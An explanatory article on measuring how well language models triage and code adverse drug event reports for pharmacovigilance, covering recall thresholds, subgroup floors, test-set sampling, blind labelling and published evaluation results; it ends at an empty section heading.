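Let *p* be the probability that a report describes an unlabelled serious event. If the system leaves the report alone, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. If it flags the report, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

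*p* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

Now divide both sides by the cost of a false alarm, and write *r* for the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The condition becomes *p* × *r* > 1 − *p*, which gives

*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, *r* is 1 and the system should flag a case when the probability that it is serious reaches 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 1%, and if it is 999 times as bad, 0.1%. A company that asks a language model "Is this case serious, yes or no?" has still accepted some value of *r* without knowing what it is.

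Few people can put a number on the harm of missing a serious case, so it is easier to ask the safety physicians how many harmless reports they would read to avoid missing one. If they answer 99 and each report takes ten minutes, they are willing to spend about sixteen and a half hours to find one more serious case.

In the running example, 28% of the flagged reports are target cases, compared with 1 in 932 of the unflagged ones. Reading the flagged reports is worthwhile if *r* is above about 2.6, and reading the rest as well is worthwhile only if *r* is above 931. Most companies would probably give a value between these two, and for them using the vendor's model is better than reading every report or reading none.

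Even so, another setting may be better than 95% recall. Suppose that with a lower threshold the same model reaches 99% recall while its specificity falls to 85%. It finds 40 more serious cases but raises 4,900 more false alarms, or about 123 for each extra case. A company with an *r* of 200 should use the lower threshold, but one with an *r* of 99 should not. Comparing two settings this way is a useful check on a requirement because it shows how many working hours the last few points of recall take.

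The formula requires calibrated probabilities. Of all the reports that a model rates at 5%, about 5% should turn out to be target cases. If the true share is 20%, a company that reads only reports rated 10% or higher will skip many that it meant to read. A language model's statement that it is "95% confident" can't be relied on as a probability until someone has compared such statements with the outcomes.

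### Five good steps in a row

A vendor may quote 99% accuracy for each step in its system, but a report passes through several steps, and the record is right only if every step is. If five steps are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right 95.1% of the time (0.99⁵). In the running example, about 2,450 reports a year would contain at least one error. For the whole chain to reach 99%, each step would need to be right about 99.8% of the time.

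The same multiplication applies to recall. If the intake step loses 2% of the 1,000 hidden serious cases before they reach the seriousness model, a model with 95% recall finds 931 of the original 1,000. The requirement should therefore be measured from the messages the company receives, not from the input to the last model.

CIOMS describes a trial in which a drug company used GPT-4, now an old model, to extract an average of 69.4 data points per case. People checked every output and had to correct an average of 2.4 data points per case, which means about 96.5% accuracy per field. A company would plan its review very differently depending on how the errors were distributed, which these averages don't show. If the errors were independent, only about 9% of cases would have had none, but if they were all in a quarter of the cases, the other three quarters would have been error-free.

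A chain of steps can be more reliable when their errors are correlated. If all five steps fail on the same difficult 1% of reports, the chain is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.1% if their errors were independent.

A backup model helps less when it tends to miss the same cases as the first. Suppose a second model, also with 95% recall, checks every report the first did not flag. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 5% of 5%, which is 2 or 3 serious cases a year instead of 50. If the second model misses half of what the first missed, the pair misses 25. If the second model reads only a summary written by the first, as in the case of the missing overnight stay, it may miss all 50. A vendor that multiplies the two error rates should have to show how often both models fail on the same report.

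Errors can also cluster by drug. Suppose ten of the 1,000 hidden cases concern Brenavil. If the model's 50 misses are random, it will miss half a Brenavil case on average. But Brenavil patients might all describe a hospital stay with a phrase the model doesn't recognise, and then it could miss all ten. Ball and Dal Pan's criteria for full automation include whether experts who examine a system's errors can see any obvious pattern in them. The requirement should include this check as well as the recall figure.

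### Separate floors for the cases that matter most

An average recall of 95% allows 50 misses, and any of them could be deaths. A model may not find deaths more easily than other cases in the running example, because the example contains only cases that people failed to label. The deaths among them will tend to be mentioned indirectly, as when a widow asks to stop her late husband's repeat order.

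The remedy is to set a minimum recall, or floor, for each group in which a miss is especially harmful. The figures below are illustrative. Each report counts only in the first row that fits it, and the last column shows a system with exactly 95% recall overall.

| Group | Hidden serious cases a year | Floor | Misses allowed | Misses by a system with 95% average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 40 | 99% | 0 | 12 |
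| Designated serious events | 100 | 99% | 1 | 15 |
| New products | 150 | 98% | 3 | 10 |
| Pregnancy | 60 | 98% | 1 | 8 |
| All others | 650 | 95% | 32 | 5 |

This system would pass a requirement of 95% on average while missing 30% of the deaths. It fails four of the five floors.

Designated serious events are conditions that medicines often cause and that can kill. The company draws up a short list of them in advance. Ball and Dal Pan's examples of reports worth a special search are those of anaphylaxis (a sudden, severe allergic reaction), liver injury from drugs and Stevens–Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. New products need their own minimum requirement because little is known about them and a few reports can determine whether a signal appears. CIOMS also mentions novel substances as a higher-risk context. In pregnancy, the harm may be to the child and may be discovered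 only months later, so a company that overlooks the pregnancy will not know to ask about the birth.

The published guidance does not set minimum figures for each group, as this scheme does. Ball and Dal Pan propose extra checks for drugs and events that are rare or of particular concern, and CIOMS recommends analysing performance by subgroup. Adding minimums would be a small further step, and a subgroup result is easy to ignore if it can't cause a system to fail.

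Each additional minimum requirement raises the chance that a good system will fail by bad luck, and a company that splits its cases into thirty groups will have too few in each to measure performance usefully. Four or five groups seem manageable. Even then, one year of incoming reports includes far too few deaths to demonstrate a recall of 99%, so the test set has to come from another source.

The model also doesn't have to meet a floor on its own. The company can tell from the product name which reports concern a new medicine, and it can have a person read all of them. If Brenavil brings in 1,000 reports in its first year, reading them would take about 170 hours. Reports of deaths and pregnancies are harder to set aside for a person to read, because someone or something must first recognise them from the text. A simple word search that runs independently of the model can help, though it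 would have to include phrases such as "my late husband".

### The case nobody has seen before

All these figures come from past cases, but pharmacovigilance exists partly to find harms that nobody has seen before. A model trained on old reports might treat the first sign of a new harm as noise. Kjoersvik and Bate (2022) discuss this risk in *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance*. They take the term "black swan" from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who uses it for an event that nobody predicted, that has an extreme impact, and that people afterwards explain as if it had been predictable.

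Their reply depends on distinguishing medical outliers, which contradict what doctors believe at the time, from data outliers, which look different from earlier reports. Intake software has to cope only with data outliers, and many famous surprises were mostly medical outliers.

Cisapride, a stomach medicine, turned out to disturb the heart's rhythm by prolonging the QT interval, a measurement on a heart tracing. Some experts rejected the link as implausible, but QT prolongation was a well-known reaction with a familiar name, so a model could have recorded each report correctly without judging whether cisapride was to blame. In the same way, a model could have recorded the reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, after the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield, since those reports were unusual for their number rather than their content.

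Practolol, a heart drug, is the harder example. It caused a previously unknown syndrome that affected the eyes and skin and scarred the lining of the abdomen, and the early reports described the syndrome in unspecific terms. Kjoersvik and Bate class the case as both a medical and a data outlier, and conclude that such cases make monitoring the model essential. They add a fourth case, the immune-like disorders that people linked to silicone breast implants. An intake model could not have helped there, because reports reached the safety systems late or not at all.

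They also describe how careless automation could do damage. A duplicate checker might flag a sudden run of similar, unfamiliar reports as copies of one case when they are the first cases of a new reaction. A data-cleaning tool might "correct" a strange but true value, such as by changing ten tablets to one, and so erase an overdose.

The argument is persuasive for reactions like cisapride's, which is probably most of them, but weaker for those like practolol's. Kjoersvik and Bate want a model to report its confidence and to refer a case to a person when it can't make a prediction, but that safeguard works only if the model's confidence drops when a case is unfamiliar. A language model can turn an odd description into an ordinary one with no sign of doubt. "My eyes feel full of sand and my stomach has gone hard as a board" might become *Dry eye* and *Abdominal distension*. Both terms are defensible,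 but they would no longer show that the combination was odd. Both men work for large drug companies, and an industry body supported their work, which is a reason to test the claim before relying on it.

A recall figure can't cover this risk, because nobody can put unprecedented reactions in a test set. The requirement can include rules instead. The system should keep the reporter's own words next to every code, never alter an implausible value without a person's approval, and not automatically merge similar reports about a new product.

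### Is it enough to match people?

Kjoersvik and Bate want automated intake to bring new safety problems to light at least as reliably and quickly as a more manual process would. They note that manual processing may not always have handled black swans (rare, unexpected events) well either. Ball and Dal Pan likewise ask that people and software together perform at least as well as the people alone did. Where a system can't match established human performance, CIOMS calls for manual steps with a person in full control of the result.

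All of this assumes that someone has measured how well people do the task. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, searched the literature on coding and found 520 studies. Twelve qualified, and only one of those compared coders with each other. In that study, the two coders differed on 12% of the codes. Independent physicians judged that 8% of all codes deviated from the original description.

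*Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information* found better results for terms that patients entered themselves. An expert reviewer considered the MedDRA code appropriate for 3,140 of 3,234 entries, or 97.1%. This excludes 95 entries that the reviewer could not assess, including one where a patient wrote only "blood pressure" and later explained that it was high. A model would also struggle with such vague entries, so the comparable human figure for unfiltered reports is probably lower.

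These rates concern coding, and the first comes from clinical trials. They are weak evidence of how often a case handler overlooks an overnight stay mentioned in the fourth sentence of an e-mail. A company that wants to use its staff as the benchmark usually has to measure them on the same task, for example by having a second team reread old cases without seeing the first team's decisions. An Italian regional centre did something similar in *Pillars and Pitfalls of the New Pharmacovigilance Legislation*, re-evaluating case reports and checking their codes for overdose, misuse and medication error against EMA's guidance.

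The requirement also depends on which human process the model is compared with. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* distinguishes data entry by one person from entry by two people who work independently while a third resolves their differences. A model that matches the accuracy of a single case handler may not match that of the three-person process.

Human disagreement also limits how high a sensible requirement can be. If two trained coders differ on 12% of codes, a model's average agreement with the two can't exceed 94%. Requiring 99% agreement with a single coder would then mostly reward imitating that coder's habits. Before setting such a figure, the company should have several people label the test cases and settle their differences.

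One strong argument for accepting human parity is that a stricter requirement can delay an improvement. Suppose there are 1,000 hidden serious cases a year, of which staff find 90% and the model finds 95%. Requiring 99% before switching would leave 100 cases a year undiscovered instead of 50.

A model and a team of case handlers can make the same number of errors but cause different amounts of harm. Case handlers have different habits, so if one overlooks a phrase, another will probably catch it. A model repeats its mistakes, so it can miss an entire safety signal even if its average error rate is lower than the staff's. A repeated error is easier to fix once somebody has found it, but by then the affected reports may have been in the wrong queue for months.

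A model can therefore reasonably replace people if it matches a measured human baseline and also meets the minimum requirements for deaths, designated events, new products and pregnancy. Some companies will find that their own staff fall below those minimums, and they will need to fix their existing process whether or not they buy the model.

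## Building a test that can detect missed rare cases

A minimum of 99% recall for deaths is useful only if a test can show that a system falls below it. Many tests can't, because a random sample of reports contains few target cases and the usual ways of collecting more favour the easy ones. Because the order of work matters, the company first defines the target, then writes labelling rules, draws the sample, has people label it without seeing the model's answers, freezes the system, runs the test and reads the errors one by one.

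Norén and colleagues' paper on rare events includes a checklist for people who build or buy such systems. It draws on three studies from Uppsala Monitoring Centre, the WHO collaborating centre in Sweden that maintains VigiBase. One tested a rule-based search for pregnancy reports, another a duplicate detector, and the third a language model that blacks out people's names. CIOMS gives similar advice, but Norén helped lead the drafting of its report, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. None of the three studies tested whether software overlooks a serious event in an e-mail, but their methods are relevant because each team had to count rare items in real reports.

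### Defining the target and writing the rules

For the Brenavil inbox, the target might be "a message whose text gives reason to think that a patient who took one of our medicines met a seriousness criterion". The definition is limited to the text because annotators (the people who label the test reports) might otherwise also use, for example, a hospital letter that arrived a week later. They would then mark some messages as serious even though the text gives no hint of it, and no model could detect those.

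*A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper on duplicates cited above, had this problem. It used pairs that national regulators had confirmed as duplicates. The regulators often knew more about a case than VigiBase records, so even a person working from VigiBase alone could not have recognised every pair.

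The definition should also specify the unit to be counted. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (Meldau, Bista and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model found 87% of the individual words that were names or parts of names, but removed every name from only 58 of the 71 narratives that contained any (82%). The 82% is the relevant figure for privacy because one leaked surname can identify a patient. The unit should be the report for triage and the event for extraction, since a model extracting events can find one in an e-mail, such as dizziness, and miss another, such as palpitations.

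Written rules then settle borderline cases, such as whether "kept in overnight" counts as a hospital admission or "we thought we'd lost her" counts as danger to life. Meldau and colleagues counted doubtful strings such as "Person A" as names, to be safe. Annotators also need an "unclear" label, and the company should decide in advance how to score cases that receive it.

Two people should try the rules on the same few hundred reports before the main work starts. Their raw agreement means little when targets are rare, because two people who each flag 2% of reports at random will agree on 96% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by giving 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Barrett and colleagues' two annotators had a kappa of 0.67 when judging whether pairs were duplicates. At that level, a difference of a few points between two systems' scores may depend on which annotator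 the company treats as correct.

Coding needs extra rules because several MedDRA terms can suit the same words. "My blood pressure has shot up" could reasonably be coded as *Blood pressure increased* or *Hypertension*. CIOMS cautions against treating a term close to the reference answer as an error. But a test shouldn't accept every nearby term either, because closeness in the dictionary is a poor guide to clinical meaning. The two blood pressure terms belong to different system organ classes, while *Palpitations* and *Cardiac arrest* share one.

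It is better for annotators to list the acceptable terms for each phrase before anyone runs the model. If the model proposes a term that nobody listed, an expert can judge it next to the annotators' terms without knowing which came from the model. The company can then report the share of exact matches and the share of acceptable terms separately.

### How many target cases the test needs

Suppose a model's true recall is exactly 99%. The chance that it finds all of *n* independent target cases is 0.99ⁿ. For a clean result to be convincing, this chance should be no more than 5%:

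0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

A test with 299 target cases and no misses shows, with 95% confidence, that recall is above 99%. If the model misses a case, the test must be larger to support the same conclusion.

| Recall to show, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 98% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
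| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The company must choose a column before the test. If it starts with 299 cases and adds 174 more after a single miss, the chance of passing a model with only 99% recall rises from 5% to about 7.6%, and each further extension raises it more.

Good systems also often fail small tests. A model with a true recall of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of finding all the cases in a 299-case test. With 628 cases and two misses allowed, its chance of passing is 39%. To show that recall is at least 99%, a company needs either a model that is much better than that or a very large test.

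Finding 299 target cases at the running example's prevalence of 2% would take about 15,000 random reports, which one person would need about 2,500 hours to read at ten minutes each. Hidden deaths are rarer, with 40 among 50,000 reports a year, so a random sample would need about seven and a half years of reports to include 299.

### Sampling without losing the hard cases

To save time, many testers build a set in which half the reports are target cases. As with the inbox model earlier, this inflates precision: the vendor's model would score 95% on such a set, against 28% in use. The expected precision at any prevalence is

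precision = (recall × prevalence) / [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The formula gives the right answer only if the harmless reports in the test are as confusing as those the model receives in practice. CIOMS recommends the more direct method of running the model on a random sample of real reports and having people check everything it flags. Barrett and colleagues fed random pairs of medicine reports to their duplicate detector until it had flagged 100 pairs, which took 20.5 billion pairs, and a doctor then judged those 100. A sample like this gives a fair estimate of precision for that model only, and no estimate of recall, because nobody checks what the model didn't flag.

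Enrichment can also inflate recall. Suppose the company collects serious cases by searching for words such as "hospital", "admitted" and "died". Of the 1,000 hidden serious cases, 700 contain one of these words, and the model finds 690 of them. It finds only 260 of the other 300, which have phrases like "kept in overnight". Its true recall is 95%, but its recall on a test set built from the search would be 98.6%. Norén and colleagues list the lack of difficult target cases as a typical pitfall in tests for rare events.

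The pregnancy study used a safer kind of enrichment. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Pregnancy algorithm* describes a search that uses only the structured fields of a report. To raise the share of pregnancies in the labelled test set, the researchers first removed everyone aged 45 or over and men aged 18 or over, which left 7,874 reports, including 253 pregnancy cases. They measured precision on a separate random sample of 30,000 reports. Removing people who are very unlikely to be pregnant keeps pregnancies described in unusual words in the test, whereas a search for the word "pregnant" would lose them. The filter still drops a few real cases, such as a pregnant woman of 46.

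Serious events can't be filtered this way, since they happen to people of every age and sex. But the company can still use a keyword search if it gives every report a known chance of selection. In two-stage sampling, a simple method, such as a keyword search, first sorts the reports into groups, and annotators then read a larger share of the groups where target cases are more likely. If they read one in five reports with a keyword and one in fifty without, each target case they find counts as 5 cases in the first group and 50 in the second when the company estimates the total. The estimate then includes hard cases that the keywords miss, although it is based on few of them.

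Evaluators can also sort reports by whether the model flagged them. In the running example, the model flags 3,400 reports and leaves 46,600 unflagged. Reviewers check all the flagged reports and confirm 950 serious cases. Annotators then read a random 2,000 of the unflagged reports and find two misses. Scaled to all 46,600 unflagged reports, that is about 47 misses and a recall of 95%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two misses. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.012% to 0.36%, or from 6 to 168 missed cases, so recall could be between about 85% and 99%. Reading 10,000 unflagged reports and finding 11 misses would narrow the range for recall to about 91% to 97%.

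Reading more of the reports that the model scored just below its threshold finds more missed cases but hardly improves the guarantee on recall. Suppose a company reads 1,000 of the 4,600 highest-scoring unflagged reports and finds nine missed cases, then reads 1,000 of the remaining 42,000 and finds none. The nine represent about 41 missed cases among the 4,600. But finding none in the second sample is still compatible with about 126 among the 42,000, so recall could again be as low as 85%. The company has nine errors to learn from instead of two, but to improve the guarantee it would have to read more of the low-scoring reports.

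For deaths, a better source is old cases in which later information settled what happened. The company can take deaths it learned of from a follow-up letter or death certificate and keep the cases in which the first message already contained a hint. These will include deaths that staff overlooked at first. They are not a random sample, because some families never write again, but they are much harder to detect than the deaths a keyword search would find. Staff can also write test messages, such as a widow's request to stop her husband's repeat order. Failures on these invented messages can reveal weaknesses in the model, but a high score on them cannot be used to estimate recall on real messages.

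### Labelling the reports blind

In the running example, testing the model against the labels in the company's old case files would give the wrong result. Nobody labelled the 1,000 hidden cases as serious, so the test would count each of the model's 950 correct finds as a false alarm. Old labels also follow the rules of their time. CIOMS advises companies that reuse them to clarify what each category meant and to leave out labels based on outdated principles.

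Annotators labeling new test data can miss the same cases as the model. Suppose they find 900 of 1,000 serious cases, and the model misses 50, including 40 that the annotators also missed. The test will then count only ten of the model's misses, and the model's measured recall will be 98.9% instead of 95%.

People are especially likely to miss targets they rarely see. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51% of them. A majority vote among seven students did even worse, because voting amplifies an error that most voters make. In a field experiment with 290 users of a labelling platform, the researchers kept the share of cancerous cells in the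 unlabelled images at 20% and varied their share in the images on which users received feedback. Users missed fewer cancerous cells when half the feedback images showed them, but raised more false alarms.

Trained case handlers reading e-mails may well do better than students looking at cells. The tendency to miss rare cases is still a good reason for caution, since serious cases make up only 2% of the running example. A company can mix known serious cases into the annotators' work and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. This keeps them alert and measures their own recall. The known cases must not count in the model's score.

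The rule for combining two readers' labels affects how many serious cases the test set keeps. If each reader independently finds 90% of them, requiring both to flag a report keeps only 81%, while sending every report that either reader flags to a third person could keep 99%. The gain is smaller if both readers overlook the same phrases. Double reading also doubles the hours, and CIOMS recognises the trade-off between careful labels and a large test set. It seems sensible to use two readers for the reports most likely to contain a target, and for a random share of the rest to check what single readers miss.

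Annotators should work from the original message without seeing the model's answer or the extracted fields. A reader who sees "non-serious" beside an e-mail tends to look less hard for a mention of an overnight hospital stay. CIOMS also prefers annotators who don't know which model is being tested.

### Freezing the system and checking for leaks

Before the test, the company fixes everything that could change an answer: the model version, the prompt instructions, the threshold, the software that prepares the text, and the MedDRA version. It should record all of these with the date. Researchers often leave such details out. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Among those that named a model, about a third did not give enough detail to identify the exact system, and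 among randomised trials, half did not.

CIOMS wants developers to finish their design choices before they first see the test set, because picking the design that scores best on that set inflates the reported result. Suppose a vendor tries 20 prompts on the same 100 target cases, and each prompt has a true recall of 95%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score 98% or higher about nine times in ten. Real prompts tend to fail on the same cases, so the effect will be smaller, but the winning score will still be too high. Barrett and colleagues kept one tenth of their own labelled pairs untouched until their model was final. Meldau and colleagues used software to pick training narratives likely to contain names, but tested on a random sample of 5,042 narratives.

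A large language model may have been trained on public test data, including the answers, and on published case reports. A model that appears to detect a rare reaction in a journal article may be reproducing information from that article or from a later review that discussed it. CIOMS notes that public test sets exist for only some drug safety tasks and treats them as a complement to testing on data from the intended use.

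The safest test material is the company's own unpublished messages received after the model's training cutoff. If the company rents the model, its contract should stop the vendor from training on these messages. To check whether a public test set has leaked into the training data, testers can change the drug names, dates and wording while keeping the medical facts, and see whether the score falls. A lower score on new messages than on the public set doesn't prove a leak, because the new messages may be harder. If an older, simpler program's score falls by the same amount between the two sets, difficulty is the likelier cause.

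Even a carefully designed vendor test may not reflect the reports a buyer receives. In the Uppsala Monitoring Centre podcast interview *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2*, Norén recommends a pilot study on one's own use case and expects many buyers to be disappointed by systems that don't perform as promised.

### Running the same case more than once

A generative model can give different answers to the same message. CIOMS suggests measuring the stability of the output separately. The simplest way is to run every target case several times and record how many times the model finds it.

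Suppose the test has 300 target cases and the model runs five times on each. It finds the case in 1,425 of the 1,500 runs, so its average recall is 95%. The 75 failures could be 15 cases missed every time or 75 cases missed once each. If the same 15 fail every time, running the model again won't help, and someone should look for a phrase or language those cases share. If the failures are scattered, a second run would find nearly all the missed cases, but it would also raise more false alarms.

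Five runs are enough to reveal a badly unstable model but not a slightly unstable one. A case that the model finds nine times in ten will pass all five runs 59% of the time. The company must also base its confidence interval on the 300 independent cases rather than the 1,500 runs, because repeating a case doesn't add a new one. Nor do repeated runs test how the model handles phrases that none of the cases contain.

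The test should follow the process the company will use. If the live system reads each message once, the relevant figure is the average recall of single runs, since the best of five runs would overstate recall. If the live system combines three runs by a vote, the company should test the vote. Some models let the user fix the random numbers behind the output so that each run gives the same answer. CIOMS points out that this doesn't make the system any more stable. A small change in the message, such as moving the mention of the overnight stay to the first sentence, could still change the result.

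### Splitting the results by language, reporter and product

The older duplicate detector in Barrett and colleagues' study had a precision of 41% on medicine reports worldwide. In one African country with 19,042 reports, it flagged 42,933 pairs, and a doctor who checked 15 of them found no true duplicates. Removing the suspected duplicates would have deleted 30% of that country's reports. The method relied on worldwide reporting patterns, which did not fit the medicines and reactions common there. Fifteen pairs were enough to expose the failure, because if precision had been 41% in that country too, the chance of all 15 being wrong would have been about 0.04%.

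Approving a system for a group takes many more cases than rejecting it. If the test includes 30 serious cases in German and the model finds them all, the company can say with 95% confidence only that recall in German is above 90%. It should choose the important groups in advance and collect enough cases for each. For an enquiries desk, these are likely to be the main languages, patients and health professionals, and new and old products. Reports that arrive by different routes may also need separate figures, since the pregnancy search found 75% of cases overall but 91% of those in the standard electronic format.

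Oversampling small groups changes the average, so the company has to weight the results by each group's share of messages in actual use. Suppose the test has equal numbers of English and German cases, and recall is 98% in English and 88% in German. The plain average is 93%. If nine in ten serious messages are in English and the rest are in German, the expected recall in use is 97%. The company still needs to set a separate minimum recall for German cases, whichever average it reports.

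A test set can also contain too many cases with a feature that makes them easier to detect. Many of the confirmed duplicates from Spain, the Netherlands and the UK carried a case number linking the two reports, but few duplicates in VigiBase have one, so Barrett and colleagues measured recall again with that feature switched off. Similarly, if someone has already ticked the "serious" box on test reports, a company could hide the box from the model.

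### Reading the errors one by one

Norén and colleagues propose a structured case-level examination to complement the statistics. The idea is to look at individual results in a planned way.

In the name-redaction study, the model left at least one name, or part of one, in 13 narratives. An expert who did not yet know the details of the model's design graded each leak using a guideline written beforehand. One leak could identify the patient directly, two could do so in combination with other details, and ten were unlikely to identify anyone. The expert also looked for useful medical information that the model had wrongly blacked out. He judged the redacted text before seeing the hidden words, so that they wouldn't influence his first judgment.

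For missed serious cases, a reviewer could record the following about each one:

- the phrase that should have led the model to flag the report
- the seriousness criterion, and the deadline that the company would have missed
- the step that lost the information
- whether a trained person would have found it in the same text
- whether the other misses share the product, language or wording

Some apparent misses will turn out to be ambiguous. CIOMS gives the example of "AF" left visible by a redaction tool, which could be a patient's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation. A full name left visible after "Mr" is a much worse failure, although each counts as one miss. If reviewers also find labels that are wrong, they should check a sample of the model's answers marked correct just as closely, because correcting only the labels that count against the model would unfairly raise its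 score.

A model may score well because most of the test cases say "admitted to hospital" in plain words, so the cases it got right also deserve review. If few of them contain indirect descriptions, the test was too easy, whatever the recall. Comparing the reports on which the new system and the current process disagree shows which kinds of case the company would gain or lose by switching.

Once developers have read the model's errors on a test set, they can no longer use that set to support a new recall claim. If they see that the model overlooks "kept in overnight", they can add the phrase to the prompt, and the model will then pass on that case without necessarily recognising "they wouldn't let her go home". They can still use the old set to check that a change has broken nothing, but to make a new claim of 99% recall they need another 299 target cases that they have not seen.

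## What evaluations of adverse event extraction have found

Published tests give fairly good evidence that language models find most adverse events that a text states plainly, but little evidence about whether they find serious events mentioned only in passing, like the overnight stay in Helen Marsh's e-mail.

Kim and colleagues reviewed 83 studies. The largest group, 26 studies, tested models on clinical notes and other hospital records. Ten used social media and similar patient posts, only four dealt with screening articles or retrieving safety documents, and hardly any dealt with company inboxes.

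Two reviewers independently rated every study. One found a high risk of bias in the evaluation design of 58 studies, and the other in 63. They rated 42 and 45 studies, or about half, as high-risk for external validity, meaning whether a result is likely to hold elsewhere. Under the strict scoring rule, a single "no" in a category made a study high-risk, and nobody has independently validated the rating scheme. Even so, the review found only a few studies that repeated a result at other institutions, in other languages or on other kinds of text. Prospective studies, which follow a model on new cases as they arrive, were also scarce.

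Many of the studies report a score without a confidence interval. GPT-4 had one of the highest scores in the review, an F1 of 0.921 for extracting the names of adverse reactions, after researchers prompted it to find and correct its own errors. Kim and colleagues found neither a sample size nor a confidence interval for that score, and the study reported no test on outside data.

### Hospital notes

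The most detailed recent test comes from China. In *Intelligent Framework for Adverse Drug Event Identification Using Large Language Models*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 19,983 notes that staff at several large hospitals wrote between 2007 and 2023. They tested the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 and the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

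Each model was tested with three prompts. The first contained only instructions, and the second added rules on what counts as an adverse drug event. The third also supplied the five most similar passages from a library of labelled cases, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). GPT-4o improved the most. Of the notes that contained an event, it found 64% with the first prompt, 70% with the second and 92% with the third. DeepSeek-V3 did best overall, and the table shows its results with the third prompt.

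| Test set | What counts as finding a note's event | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,510 notes, about half with an event | Any drug or reaction overlaps with the reference | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| The same notes | The sentence matches | 85.4% | 98.0% |
| The same notes | Sentence, drugs and reactions all match | 54.8% | 96.9% |
| Samples of 1,000 notes, 4.6% with an event | Any drug or reaction overlaps | 94.5% | 71.9% |
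| The same samples | Sentence, drugs and reactions all match | 54.7% | 59.5% |

The gap between 94.7% and 54.8% recall comes entirely from the matching rule. Some mismatches are trivial, such as "nausea and vomiting" entered as one reaction instead of two, but others are not. Of the 1,228 notes with an event, DeepSeek-V3 missed about 66 altogether. In another 376, it found the right sentence but got a drug or reaction wrong. The most common error, in about 41% of these discrepancies, was a missing reaction, such as a rash, raised liver enzymes or a low platelet count. The model therefore missed roughly 150 reactions in notes that the most lenient rule counts as successes. If a note mentions nausea and a low platelet count and the model returns only the nausea, the note still counts towards the 94.7%.

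Precision fell from 98% to 72% when events became rare, as the formula in the previous section predicts. Per 1,000 notes, the model raised about 17 false alarms, a light load for a reviewer, and missed two or three notes with an event. The recall figure is uncertain because each sample had only about 46 notes with an event, and the 95% interval runs from 87% to 100%.

The 4.6% prevalence is puzzling because Ma and colleagues say they drew these samples at random from the original 19,983 notes. They count 2,789 notes with an event in one part of that collection, which is already 14% of the whole. The 4.6% probably reflects how they composed the samples, so a hospital should measure its own prevalence. They also don't mention removing the notes that had gone into the case library. If some stayed in, the five examples given to the model may have included the labelled answer. Such leakage can't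 explain most of the result, because the prompt with rules and no library still reached 91% recall and 74% precision.

The reference labels raise a more serious doubt. Another language model, Qwen-turbo, labelled the notes first, and clinical pharmacists then corrected its labels. The two pharmacists who checked the test notes agreed well (kappa 0.86), but both had seen Qwen-turbo's labels and may have missed the same events. True recall could therefore be lower than 94.7%.

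All three models got the same fifteen notes wrong, so combining them would still have produced errors on those notes. In three of the notes, the models missed an event that the doctor only suspected the drug had caused, as in "drug-related etiology suspected". Drug safety reporting depends on such suspicions. In the other twelve, the models reported an event where the reference had none. For example, doctors had stopped the antibiotic amikacin to prevent kidney damage that had not happened, and several patients had reacted to blood transfusions.

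A reference standard made for clinical use can count an output as wrong when a company's safety department would consider it correct, and this happened with at least one of these twelve "errors". The patient had low blood sugar at night and in the early morning, and the doctor reduced the insulin dose. The pharmacists decided that the note didn't contain enough evidence that insulin was the cause. But a company that receives such an account unprompted has to report it in the US whether or not it thinks the drug was the cause, so it would want the model to flag the note.

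Scores were much lower on American notes. A 2026 preprint, *Relationship Extraction for Adverse Drug Events in Clinical Notes*, tested how well GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the open model Llama 3.3-70B could link each adverse event to the drug that caused it. It used 505 inpatient notes from a public research set and 2,555 outpatient notes from a medical centre in New England. GPT-4o performed best, with an F1 of 0.524, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.381.

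Much of the gap between the preprint's results and the Chinese results probably comes from a difference in the task. Ma and colleagues tested whether a note contained an event, while the preprint's task was to identify the drug and the event as a pair. The models in the preprint sometimes reported an old allergy as a new reaction, or the condition being treated as a side effect. In a Brenavil report, the second error would mean recording the patient's migraine as an adverse event.

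Older, smaller models have scored far higher than GPT-4o on the same 505 notes. The review *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (2025) reports 93% precision and 96% recall at classifying relations for a version of BERT, a language model that classifies text instead of writing it. The comparison favours BERT because researchers had fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on labelled examples of the task. It also probably received notes in which people had already marked the drugs and events, while GPT-4o had to find them itself.

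*Performance and Reproducibility of Large Language Models in Named Entity Recognition* (Dietrich and Hollstein, 2024) found that GPT-4 without any examples was about as good as a small fine-tuned model at spotting individual medical terms. The small model was significantly better at matching products to events. A company with a few thousand labelled cases should therefore test a fine-tuned model alongside a prompted one, especially for reports that mention several medicines.

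### Patients' own words and dictionary codes

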